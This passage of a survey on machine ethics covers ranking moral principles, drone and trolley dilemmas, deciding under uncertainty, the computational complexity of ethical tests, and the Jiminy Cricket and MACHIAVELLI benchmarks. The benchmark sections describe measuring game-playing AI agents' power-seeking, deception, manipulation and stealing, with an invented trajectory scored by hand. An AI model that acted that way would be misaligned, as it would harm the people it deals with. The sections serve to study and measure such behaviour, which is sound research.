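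A case adapted from Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant illustrates the last step. A man is hiding in a woman's house from someone who wants to kill him. The would-be killer asks her where the man is and threatens to kill her if she doesn't cooperate. Her moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and she also wants to avoid trouble. She ranks three principles, listed here from highest to lowest.

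| Action | Double effect | Avoid anything a moral rule forbids | Do anything possible that a rule or desire supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| Lie | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| Refuse to answer | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy her top principle. If the program stops there, it returns both, which Cointe and colleagues count as a dilemma. If it uses the next principle to break the tie, refusing wins. Refusing is the only action that satisfies all three principles, so it would win under any ranking as long as the program breaks ties.

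Cointe and colleagues assign the entries in this table by hand. They don't explain why telling a killer where to find his victim satisfies double effect, and a different entry there could change the result for a householder who couldn't refuse. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, object more broadly that the model doesn't spell out how to determine whether an action is right or moral, and that it ignores how events cause one another.

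### Robin Hood's ranking

The Robin Hood program described at the start applies the same process to eleven possible acts. The table groups acts with the same results. Its columns use the program's names for the principles and follow Robin's ranking from left to right.

| Robin's possible acts | perfAct | dutNR | desNR | dutFst | nR | desFst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
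| Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, or court Marian | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give to anyone else, steal from Little John or Marian, or wait | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Giving to Paul is moral because Robin believes that Paul is poor, but Robin has no desire to do it. He wants to rob the rich and to court Marian, but neither is moral under any of his rules. No act therefore satisfies perfAct. The program stops at dutNR, so the other four principles have no effect on the verdict.

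### Judging by another agent's standard

Robin can check whether Little John's act was rightful and, separately, whether it was moral. For either check, Robin can use information about Little John in place of his own. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of partial information.

The judge may know the other agent's situation, meaning its beliefs, desires and available actions. Robin uses Little John's beliefs when he changes his verdict to "ethical". Alternatively, the judge may know the other agent's moral rules. This is useful for judging people with special duties, such as a doctor who must follow a medical code that doesn't bind the judge. Finally, the judge may know the other agent's principles and how it ranks them. An agent can use this knowledge to predict how others will judge it, or to check whether two agents' principles lead to the same acts.

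In the Robin Hood program, Cointe and colleagues implement fully informed judgement by replacing all of Robin's beliefs, desires and values with Little John's. Robin can then reproduce Little John's reasoning and compare the two judgements.

An agent with a cruel code may pass if it is judged by its own values. A builder who wants to make allowance for ignorance can avoid this risk by having the judge adopt only the agent's beliefs. Robin could then excuse Little John's honest mistake about who is poor while still condemning cruelty.

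### When a framework gives no verdict

Bonnemains and colleagues compare three frameworks (utilitarian, deontological and double effect) by applying them to the same dilemmas. A decision can be acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined under each framework.

The utilitarian framework compares sets of results instead of adding up numbers. A decision counts as better only if its good results and its bad results are both preferable to those of the other decision. If either comparison fails, the framework returns "undetermined" for both decisions. In the footbridge case, all three frameworks give the same verdicts as the corresponding tests by Lindner and colleagues.

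Bonnemains and colleagues also devised a dilemma about a military drone sent to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important munitions factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can continue its mission, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

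| Framework | Block the missile | Continue the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with no ranking of people and goods | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how the program compares sets of results |

The utilitarian framework initially gives no verdict because it cannot compare harm to civilians with the loss of a factory. Bonnemains and colleagues resolve this by ranking any fact about people above any fact about goods. They acknowledge that this can lead to questionable conclusions, because the size of the harm no longer matters. For example, a scratched hand would outweigh the destruction of a city's power supply if the program recorded the power cut only as a loss of goods.

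Double effect forbids blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is both a bad result and the means of saving the civilians. This resembles the smart home that could not turn on the lights during a fire. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether a machine shouldn't be expected to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk.

Double effect requires the bad results to be in proportion to the good ones. Whether it permits continuing the mission depends on which of two rules is used to extend this requirement from single facts to sets of facts. The first rule requires each bad result to be proportionate to at least one good result. The harm to civilians passes this test because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that it is proportionate to saving the factory. The second rule requires each good result to have a bad result that is proportionate to it. Continuing the mission fails this test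 because harming civilians is out of proportion to keeping the drone intact.

Some of the disagreement in the table comes from the values each framework received. The utilitarian framework always ranks people above goods, whereas the double-effect framework assumes that a factory can be worth harm to civilians. If Bonnemains and colleagues had dropped that assumption, double effect would have rejected both decisions. To test whether two principles really conflict, a builder should first give them the same valuations wherever possible.

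### Storing several theories

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) proposes Genet, a file format for moral theories that lets a machine switch between them. It has three layers: a general template, a set of standard theories, and personal versions that users can adapt within limits. For example, a utilitarian may delete a principle, while a Christian may add to the Ten Commandments but not remove any. The file also records on whose behalf the machine reasons, which beings matter morally, and whether acts or consequences determine what is right.

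Rautenbach and Keet apply four theories to three cases. The first is a version of the trolley problem in which the machine reasons on behalf of the train company. In the second, Mia, an injured alcoholic who is already drunk, asks her care robot for another drink. In the third, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal and has to decide whom to tell.

| Case | Utilitarian | Egoist | Divine command | Kantian |
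|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Switch | Switch | Don't switch | Don't switch |
| Mia's drink | Refuse | Refuse | Either | Serve it |
| Marijuana | Tell the police | Tell the parents | Tell the police | Tell the police |

The results illustrate how much can depend on the theory, but they did not come from a working judge. Genet only stores a theory, and Rautenbach and Keet sketch the arguments that a reasoning program might build from it. Some of these arguments are open to dispute, such as the claim that switching the train treats the worker as a mere means. He would not count as a means under the narrower of Lindner and Bentzen's two definitions. Selecting "Kantian" from a menu therefore does not settle which Kantian test the program will apply.

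Mia's case raises a similar difficulty. Genet has a setting for how drunk someone can be before their request stops carrying moral weight. The limit is 30% in the egoist version and 50% in the Kantian one, and Mia, at 85%, exceeds both. In the egoist version, the robot can therefore ignore her request and protect her health, but under the Kantian argument, refusing her still fails to respect her autonomy.

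Whom the machine represents can matter as much as which moral theory it uses. Rautenbach and Keet describe a smart home that detects domestic abuse. It may call the police if it reasons on behalf of the whole family, but may decide not to if it reasons on behalf of the abusive husband. The person who sets up the system can therefore change the outcome without changing any moral principle.

### Deciding under uncertainty

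The frameworks above assume that each decision has a known outcome. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption and automate a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome of each action, the program checks whether someone looking back from that outcome could still defend the choice, given what they knew when they made it.

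Suppose someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they have nothing, but they can defend the choice because they had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If they take the apple, they have no good answer to the complaint that they gave up that chance, so the procedure recommends tossing the coin.

The program compares each possible outcome of one action with each possible outcome of the other. For each moral theory in use, it checks whether an outcome is worse than the one it is compared with, and whether the action behind it was also the worse choice in advance. If both are true, the outcome counts as indefensible. The program looks for an action with no indefensible outcomes. If there isn't one, it chooses the action whose defensible outcomes have the highest total probability.

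Kolker and colleagues test this on an automated library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system knows from other students' loans that one book is very useful. If it recommends the book, the student will use it with probability 0.6. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance to

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students will find out how the library used their data.

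If passing is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the program recommends the book. It still does so if the other students' discovery counts as −1, because recommending it has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, compared with 0.3 for saying nothing. If the discovery counts as −5, the value of recommending falls to 0.29 and the program says nothing. The verdict changes at −4.8, and few people could justify valuing the discovery to one decimal place.

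Kolker and colleagues then keep the value of passing and add a rule against misusing personal data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule, so none of them is defensible. If the library says nothing, the student fails with a probability of 0.7, and the utilitarian objection still applies to that outcome. Neither action is fully defensible, but saying nothing scores 0.3 and recommending the book scores 0, so the program chooses to say nothing. Their printed algorithm cancels two objections that point in opposite directions, so saying nothing would score 1 instead, but the program would still choose it.

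The method applies the same questions to both theories but doesn't give them equal influence. If an action is certain to break a rule and the alternative would keep it, none of the action's outcomes are defensible. A utilitarian objection can never have this effect on an action that might lead to the best available outcome, because no other outcome is better. Kolker and colleagues accept that combining incompatible theories this way may produce the worst of both worlds.

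### Judges that train other agents

A judge can also shape behaviour while a simulation is running. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) use judges to train agents that distribute energy in a simulated power grid. The judges apply explicit logical rules that encode moral values. After each action, they reward the agent according to how well it followed the rules.

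Keeping the judges separate from the learners lets designers change a moral rule without rewriting the agents that have to follow it. Several judges can also assess the same agent from different points of view. In the experiments, the agents learned to comply with the judges' rules and adapted when the rules changed. This is evidence that rules can guide learning, but the experiments measured success by compliance with those same rules, so they don't show whether the rules were good. If a learner maximises a single total reward, someone also has to decide how to combine the rewards from judges that disagree.

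A reward measures how well an agent did but doesn't explain why. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a judge that gives reasons instead. Their agent must carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander about and may fall into the water, or the agent may knock them in. They will drown unless the agent pulls them out in time.

The agent stores moral reasons as rules, such as "if a person is on the bridge, wait" and "if a person is drowning, rescue them". It also stores any priorities it has learned between the rules. Before each step, it works out which rules apply and excludes every movement that would break them. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, it picks one at random.

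Suppose one person is drowning while another blocks the bridge, and the agent happens to wait. The judge reports that the agent should have performed a rescue because someone was drowning. If the agent doesn't yet have a rule that makes drowning a reason for rescue, it adds one. It then gives that rule priority over the rules it had followed, so that it will go to the rescue next time. If the agent's action was acceptable, the judge reports nothing.

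Baum and colleagues proposed this design and left its evaluation for later. Lisa Dargasz, one of the designers, built a working version for her 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. She wrote the judge's reasons and priorities by hand, including one that ranks rescuing people above not pushing anyone off the bridge. The judge's rules require the agent to take the shortest path to a drowning person and to stay off the bridge when someone is on it. Separate neural networks learn to deliver the parcel, rescue people and predict which movement might knock someone into the water.

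In the first tests, on a small set of bridge worlds, the agent learned the reasons from the judge's feedback and acted in line with them. The thesis also reports limitations in the design and the implementation. For example, the network that guards against pushing assumes that at most one movement in any situation could knock someone in.

The tests show that a judge can pass on its standard to an agent, but the standard itself is open to dispute. Dargasz argues in the thesis that an agent which pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person is arguably reasoning soundly, because it has learned to put rescue first. Dargasz also built judges with other priorities, which would teach an agent to act differently. Human judges might give contradictory feedback, for instance if one puts rescue first and another puts waiting first. Baum and colleagues leave this problem to future research,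 and plan to avoid it at first by using an automated judge with consistent rules.

### Whether ranking settles the matter

The main argument for including several explicit standards is that people hold different ones. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a robot whose obese owner asks for more chocolate muffins. An egoist robot bakes them because they please the owner, and a utilitarian robot refuses because of the cost to public health care. Whichever theory the manufacturer builds in, some of the people affected will disagree with it. Bonnemains and colleagues say that none of the frameworks they studied could deal with every situation. They also point out that writing the frameworks down formally shows where the subjective choices are, but doesn't make the frameworks objective.

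Critics can reply that ranking the principles only moves the moral choice to another part of the program. The Robin Hood example supports this objection, since its six principles can be ordered in 720 ways. The table of results implies that 288 of these orders make giving to Paul the only rightful act. Another 288 make robbing Prince John, robbing Peter and courting Marian the rightful acts. The remaining 144 put nR ahead of every other principle that any act satisfies, so all eleven acts count as rightful, and Little John's gift to Peter becomes "ethical". Nothing in the simulated world favours one order over another, and if a further principle determined the order, someone would still have to choose that principle.

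Voting has the same problem. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that voting systems might be worth considering to compare the frameworks' judgements. A vote among Lindner and colleagues' six tests would permit pulling the lever by four to two. The two tests that forbid it, do-no-harm and the Asimov rule, are closely related, and adding three more variants of them would reverse the result.

Reporting every verdict avoids ranking the principles, although the builder still decides which ones to include. A builder who fixes one principle makes the same kind of choice less visibly, so this objection is not a reason to prefer a single standard. Reporting every verdict also gives no answer to someone who needs a single decision. But a program with several standards can at least test how much the ranking matters, by trying every order when there are few principles. For the householder and the killer,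 every order selects refusing to answer, so people who disagree about the ranking can still accept the verdict. For Robin Hood, the program would have to report that the verdict depends on the ranking used.

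## How much computation a verdict needs

A program can try all 720 orders of Robin Hood's six principles almost instantly, but fifteen principles would have about 1.3 trillion orders. The computation needed for several of the tests in earlier sections can grow at a similar rate, so a judge with complete facts and an agreed standard may still take too long to reach a verdict.

### Classes of problems

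Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much more work they need as the input gets larger. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces it with a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient she likes makes one decision per ingredient. A customer who wants the best possible salad has to consider combinations, because sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good and be horrible together. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 different salads, and imagining one per second would take 34 years. Speed helps less than one might expect. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years, apparently by mistake.)

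Computer scientists measure a program's running time in steps instead of seconds, so that their results don't depend on a particular machine. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists call problems outside P intractable.

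Deciding whether a plan passes the do-no-harm test is a problem in co-NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every "no" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take far longer. To prove that a plan fails, a critic only has to name the actions that the agent could have left out to prevent the harm, and the program can confirm this by rerunning the plan once without them.

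PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and co-NP. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case, even with unlimited time and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that one such problem is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve problems that are complete for NP, co-NP or PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

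### Checking, comparing and finding

A judge needs the least computation when it only checks a recorded act against a rule. Comparing the act with everything the agent could have done instead usually takes more. A program that chooses its own actions must also find a plan that is permissible and reaches its goal.

Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is to check a finished plan under each of their principles.

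| Principle | What the program may have to search | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | The actions in the plan | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Every subset of those actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Every subset of the places where a harmful effect occurs | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same subsets, plus four quick checks | co-NP-complete |
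| Utilitarian | Every reachable state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov | Every alternative plan, for each harm | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological check takes linear time because the program reads one number per action. For the do-no-harm test, a plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 variants. A program that reran a million variants per second would take about a second for 20 actions and almost 13 days for 40.

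Lindner and colleagues show that no method is fast in every case unless P equals NP, though a cleverer method might avoid trying every subset. They do this by encoding a logic puzzle in a plan. The puzzle is to determine whether some combination of true and false values for a list of statements satisfies a set of conditions. In the plan, a harm exists from the start. Each early action makes one statement true, so leaving it out keeps that statement false. A later action removes the harm if all the conditions hold, and the last action brings the harm back. The agent could have prevented the harm only by leaving out the last action and choosing a set of early actions that solves the puzzle, so the program has to find out whether such a set exists to judge the plan.

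The utilitarian and Asimov tests are harder because the program has to consider plans other than the one it is judging. If an agent can choose among ten actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ possible plans, and simulating a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. To prove that the utilitarian test is hard, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning problem and add two good facts, each worth 1. The agent can achieve the first fact at once, but can achieve the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that stops after the first fact is permissible only if the original problem has no solution. A program that applies the utilitarian test must therefore be able to determine whether any given planning problem is solvable.

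Counting plans overstates the work in a small world, because many plans lead to the same state. A world with ten yes-or-no variables has at most 1,024 states. After each step, the program can list the states the agent could have reached and try all ten actions from each, which takes at most 204,800 updates over 20 steps. The same method works for the do-no-harm test, where the program tries both applying and skipping each action in the plan. A plan with 40 actions needs at most 81,920 updates instead of a trillion reruns. This advantage disappears in larger worlds, since each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. With 60 variables, the list could have more than 10¹⁸ entries.

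How hard it is to find a permissible plan also depends on the principle. Under the deontological principle, a program can remove the bad actions from its list and run an ordinary planner on the rest. But ordinary planning is already PSPACE-complete, so a plan may be very hard to find even if checking it is trivial. Under the do-no-harm principle, doing nothing is always permissible, so the difficulty is finding a permissible plan that also reaches the goal. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at Freiburg, describes and evaluates several approaches to generating such plans. Under utilitarianism, finding a permissible plan takes little extra work, because a program that searches every reachable state to judge one plan will also find the best one.

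### Blame, causation and intention

A program can compute degrees of blameworthiness quickly once someone has written down the agent's epistemic state. It solves the equations for each causal setting and each available action, and records whether the bad outcome occurs. With 1,000 settings and five actions, it compares 5,000 results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that this takes time polynomial in the number of settings and actions, as does deciding whether the agent intended its action.

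Those two numbers can be enormous. Twenty independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,048,576 settings. If the modeller treats a whole 20-step plan as a single action, with ten options at each step, the agent has 10²⁰ actions to compare.

Deciding whether an act was part of the cause of an outcome is harder. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner classify the problem as complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that includes NP and co-NP and lies within PSPACE. It is hard because a cause must contain nothing superfluous, so the program has to find a set of variables that meets the counterfactual condition and then rule out every smaller subset.

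Their definition of intending an outcome has the same structure, and they conjecture that applying it is equally hard. They expect it to be manageable in practice because an agent's utility usually depends on few outcomes. With 30 outcome variables, a program may have to consider more than a billion sets of variables, but only 4,525 if the agent never aims at more than three of them together. A program that relies on this limit would miss the intent of a bomber like Louis if he wanted four deaths instead of two and any one of them was reason enough to plant the bomb.

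These results suggest that judgements about the past are harder to compute than judgements about the future, even though the facts are settled. Blameworthiness, the forward-looking measure, is easier to compute than causation. Even with a complete record of what happened, the program still has to work out which changes would have made a difference to the outcome.

### Two results about deontology

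An earlier paper, Reynolds's *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005), reached a different conclusion about deontology. Reynolds defined a "satisfaction condition" for hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analysed how long each one takes to meet. He found hedonism the least complex and put the other two in equivalent classes. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, he found that both need exponential time in the worst case, which they describe as conflicting with the linear time that Lindner and colleagues found.

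The two results can both be right, because a complexity result applies to a precisely stated problem and "deontology" isn't one. Lindner and colleagues give the program a finished plan and a number for every action. Somebody has already decided that pushing a man off a bridge is worth −1, and the running time doesn't include the work of deciding that. Reynolds analysed the evaluation of actions, which the program skips because it is given the numbers.

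Suppose a hospital robot must not give patients anything harmful. If the modeller supplies a list of harmful drugs, checking a prescription for ten drugs takes ten lookups. If the duty also covers harmful combinations and the program has to work out the effect of each one, ten drugs have 1,023 combinations and 30 have more than a billion. Other versions of deontology are harder still. Olson's universal-law test, for example, requires a search for contradictions, which is undecidable in first-order logic.

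An experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius shows the same shift of work from judging to preparation. Their simulated agents faced ten situations, each with several actions whose consequences had random values between −40 and 40. One program tried every action, compared the results and chose the best. Another did the same but stored its choice as a rule for that situation. Both reached the best available results, but the program with stored rules used a twentieth of the resources the first one did. A third program repeated any action with a positive result. It was faster than the first, but its results were only satisfactory.

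The rules worked because the same ten situations kept recurring with the same consequences. The programs also had to try each action at least once to learn which was best, and Stenseke and Balkenius note that this is viable only if no action has a devastating consequence.

### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke surveys problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He bases this on intractable or undecidable problems in comparing action plans, inferring causes from probabilities, acting in changing and partly hidden environments, applying general rules, anticipating other agents, reasoning in logic, interpreting moral terms, and learning.

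The conclusion is hard to avoid if "perfect" means finding the best answer to every possible moral problem in a practical amount of time. The parts based on undecidability need no further assumption, and those based on intractability need only the common belief that P and NP differ. But the claim is weaker than it sounds for a judge in a fully specified environment.

A planning task has finitely many states, so every test by Lindner and colleagues is decidable. A test can become undecidable only if the modeller uses a more expressive language. The intractability results describe the worst case, and their proofs use plans deliberately built around logic puzzles. In the trolley cases, the utilitarian test compares only two outcomes. A world with hundreds of interacting variables may or may not be hard to search, and the way to find out is to run the judge on it.

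Some of Stenseke's reasons also concern agents that have to act. A self-driving ambulance must predict what other drivers will do, while a judge can read what they did from the record. The record helps less when the judge considers what else the ambulance could have done, because the other drivers might have reacted differently. In a simulation, the judge can find out by rerunning the drivers' programs. Unrecorded facts are a separate problem, since extra computing time can't supply them.

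Stenseke applies the same limits to people, so the conclusion doesn't imply that people judge better than machines. His Moral Tractability Thesis uses computational complexity to inform research on human morality. If human moral thinking has to be tractable, there are limits to the problems we can reasonably expect a follower of a given moral theory to solve. A utilitarian can reply that maximising welfare is what makes an act right, not a method for choosing acts, so the standard may be correct even if nobody can always apply it. This is a reasonable defence of utilitarianism, but someone building an automated judge still needs a method.

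### Breadth and depth

Stenseke expects builders to give up some optimality for efficiency. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, ask what an agent should leave out when its computing budget is fixed. They represent a moral situation as a network of people or groups that influence one another. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups that the agent represents separately, plus the number of connections between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it simulates. In their cost model, an agent with budget *B* must satisfy

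α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 1,000, a breadth of 10 allows a depth of 99. Doubling the breadth to 20 cuts the depth to 49, and a breadth of 100 leaves only 9.

Kanwal and colleagues derive this trade-off from the formula they chose, not from measurements of real agents. The formula also omits the computation needed for search. Simulating one course of action takes time proportional to breadth times depth, but they acknowledge that a planner may have to compare exponentially many courses.

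The main example is a moderator on a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A sanction makes a user less polarised at first but also creates resentment, which fades slowly and spreads through the network. The score is always negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Depth | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
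|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly cuts the moderates off from the extremists. Over a longer period, the connector's resentment spreads to everyone, so sanctioning only the extremists is better. Kanwal and colleagues call the difference in long-run value between the two choices, about 0.32, the moderator's regret.

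Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the moderator groups the extremists with the connector and has to treat everyone in a group alike, it can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead it looks. But it can safely group the two extremists together and the two moderates together, as long as the connector remains separate. Dropping detail therefore isn't harmful in itself, though the moderator may need to understand the situation well before it can tell which details are safe to drop.

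Kanwal and colleagues picked the network and its parameters to show that a short horizon can reverse a choice, so their example doesn't show how often this happens. Their model also discounts the future by 10% per step, which is mathematically convenient but is also a moral choice, because a harm ten steps away then counts for only about a third as much as the same harm now.

Kanwal and colleagues describe ethical theories as ways of saving computation: deontologists use rules to limit the plans they consider, contractualists look closely at a few people's objections, and virtue ethicists rely on habits learned in advance. They admit that these are caricatures and say they aren't arguing for any theory. Yet they measure every strategy's regret against total welfare over time, which is a consequentialist standard. By that standard, a Kantian who keeps a promise that lowers total welfare makes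 an error. She would reply that she keeps promises because breaking them is wrong, and that she would do so even with unlimited computing power.

### What approximation gives up

A judge with limited time can shorten its search in several ways, which lead to different errors. For the do-no-harm test, it might leave out at most two actions at a time. A 20-step plan then needs only 210 reruns instead of about a million. This catches the agent that poisons a man and then shoots him. But if the agent also plants a bomb that would have killed him anyway, the judge finds no avoidable harm and passes the plan.

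The only error this kind of shortcut can make is to call an impermissible plan permissible. If the program finds a subset that prevents the harm, the verdict of "impermissible" is certain, and anyone can confirm it with one rerun. A verdict of "permissible" means only that the search found no such subset. The same holds for a utilitarian judge that fully simulates a sample of the alternatives, since one better outcome is enough to make the plan impermissible. Such a judge should report how much it searched along with its verdict.

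A judge that looked only two steps ahead would wrongly condemn the moderator for sanctioning only the extremists and wrongly approve of sanctioning the connector as well. Having the full record of what the agent did doesn't solve this, because the judge still has to simulate the alternatives. The record could even make matters worse, because sanctioning only the extremists scores worse over the whole record (−0.634) than over two steps (−0.297). The judge therefore has to use the same horizon for the act and every alternative.

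A judge can also stop at the first result that is good enough, like the third program in the experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius. This may be sensible for an agent that has to act quickly, but a judge that does it replaces the principle with a more lenient one. If the threshold is a total above 0, a plan that saves one person passes even when the agent could have saved five just as easily, and a utilitarian would call that verdict wrong.

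## Labelling agents' behaviour with human annotators and language models

All the judges described so far apply a written principle, but some wrongs are easier to recognise than to define. Most people can tell a cruel joke from a friendly one, yet few could write conditions on states and actions that separate the two. People or a language model can instead label individual scenes or actions, for example as theft, deception or kindness, and a program then adds up the labels along an agent's trajectory.

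The labels serve as the moral valuation *u*, and the rule for adding them up serves as the principle *p*. As in the deontological test, the program only has to read one entry per step. Most of the work is in producing the labels, which annotators can attach to a game before anyone plays it or to the record of play afterwards.

### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. The player types commands, and the game prints a description of what happens. The games are fully specified but large, with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects in total.

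The annotators were graduate students and computer science undergraduates. They learned the language Infocom wrote the games in and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking the lines that correspond to morally relevant events. Because they labelled the code instead of recordings of play, the labels cover events that no player had triggered.

Each label has three parts. The valence is positive or negative, the focal point is the agent itself or others, and the degree runs from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3 and theft has degree 2. If an agent tries to do something and fails, the degree drops by one, to a minimum of 1, so attempted theft has degree 1.

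Hendrycks and colleagues mark a scene if at least one of five traditions treats it as morally relevant: jurisprudence, deontology, virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism. They label an act as bad if it has a bad aspect, even if something else could outweigh it. Stealing medicine for a dying child would therefore get the same label as any other theft. This makes labelling more consistent, but it leaves out the weighing needed to judge the act as a whole.

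An agent's "immorality" in one episode is the sum of the degrees of its bad acts towards others. The degrees are only ranks, but adding them treats them as amounts, so three attempted thefts count as much as one murder.

The games themselves are poor moral guides. Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. To counteract this, they gave an existing game-playing agent, CALM, an "artificial conscience". CALM uses a language model to suggest commands and learns a value *Q* for each one. A second language model, trained on short everyday scenarios with moral labels, reads each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and scores how immoral it is. If the score *f*(*a*) exceeds a threshold τ, the program lowers the command's value:

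*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − 10 if *f*(*a*) > τ, and *Q*(*c*, *a*) otherwise

Here *c* is the context and *a* is the command. A penalty of 10 is large enough to effectively ban the command. The second model receives only the command, so "I open the valve" would look harmless even if opening it flooded a room full of people.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of available score won | Immorality per percentage point won |
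|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with the artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CALM with the annotators' labels as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert's walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% and barely affected the score. (The paper's text gives a 64% reduction and improvements in 23 games, but its results give 39% and 22 games.) About half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Immorality almost disappeared when the annotators' labels replaced the model's guesses, which suggests that the main weakness was recognising bad actions. The model scored only 63.4% on a hard test of common-sense moral questions.

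The expert has the highest total immorality because the walkthrough finishes every game, and finishing sometimes requires bad acts. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also divide immorality by progress. This is fairer to agents that get further, but an agent that kills twice as many people can still get the same score if it also earns twice as many points.

### MACHIAVELLI and its measures

Alexander Pan and colleagues applied the same approach to a much larger set of games in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). Their benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, has more than 572,000 scenes from 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. They used language models to label the scenes and reported that the models did this better than human annotators.

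The claim that a model labels behaviour better than human annotators depends on whose labels count as correct. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu et al., 2025) describes the benchmark's gold-standard labels as an ensemble of experts' annotations. A model that beats other annotators by this standard agrees more closely with the experts about what counts as manipulation or unfairness, but other people might reject the experts' view.

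The benchmark has three groups of measures:

- **Power** is the agent's ability to influence the world. The labels record four sources of it: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. The program adds up the four over every scene of a playthrough, then averages over *k* playthroughs:

  Power = (1/*k*) Σ (*E*_energy + *E*_money + *E*_well-being + *E*_influence)

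- **Ethical violations** are the number of scenes in which the agent breaks a stated rule. There are thirteen types, including deception, stealing, killing, spying and trespassing.

- **Disutility** is the number of scenes in which the agent's action makes other characters worse off. If *u*(*c*) is the effect on their well-being in scene *c*, the program counts the scenes where *u*(*c*) < 0.

Disutility depends on how often the agent does harm, not on how severe each harm is, so insulting one person and burning down a village each add 1.

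Raw counts are also hard to interpret because some games offer more opportunities for crime than others. The benchmark therefore compares each agent with one that picks actions at random. It sets the random agent's average over 1,000 playthroughs at 100, so an agent with a violation score of 150 commits one and a half times as many violations as the random agent.

### A trajectory scored by hand

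Suppose a messenger has to bring a sealed letter into a walled city. The labels below are invented and leave out physical energy and the well-being component of power to keep the arithmetic short.

| What she does | Violations | Effect on others' well-being | Money | Social influence | Jiminy Cricket degree (bad acts towards others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the gate guard that she is a nurse | Deception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
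| Steals a merchant's purse | Stealing | −1 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives half the coins to a beggar | None | +1 | −1 | 0 | None |
| Threatens a clerk until he stamps her pass | Manipulation, non-physical harm | −2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Delivers the letter | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

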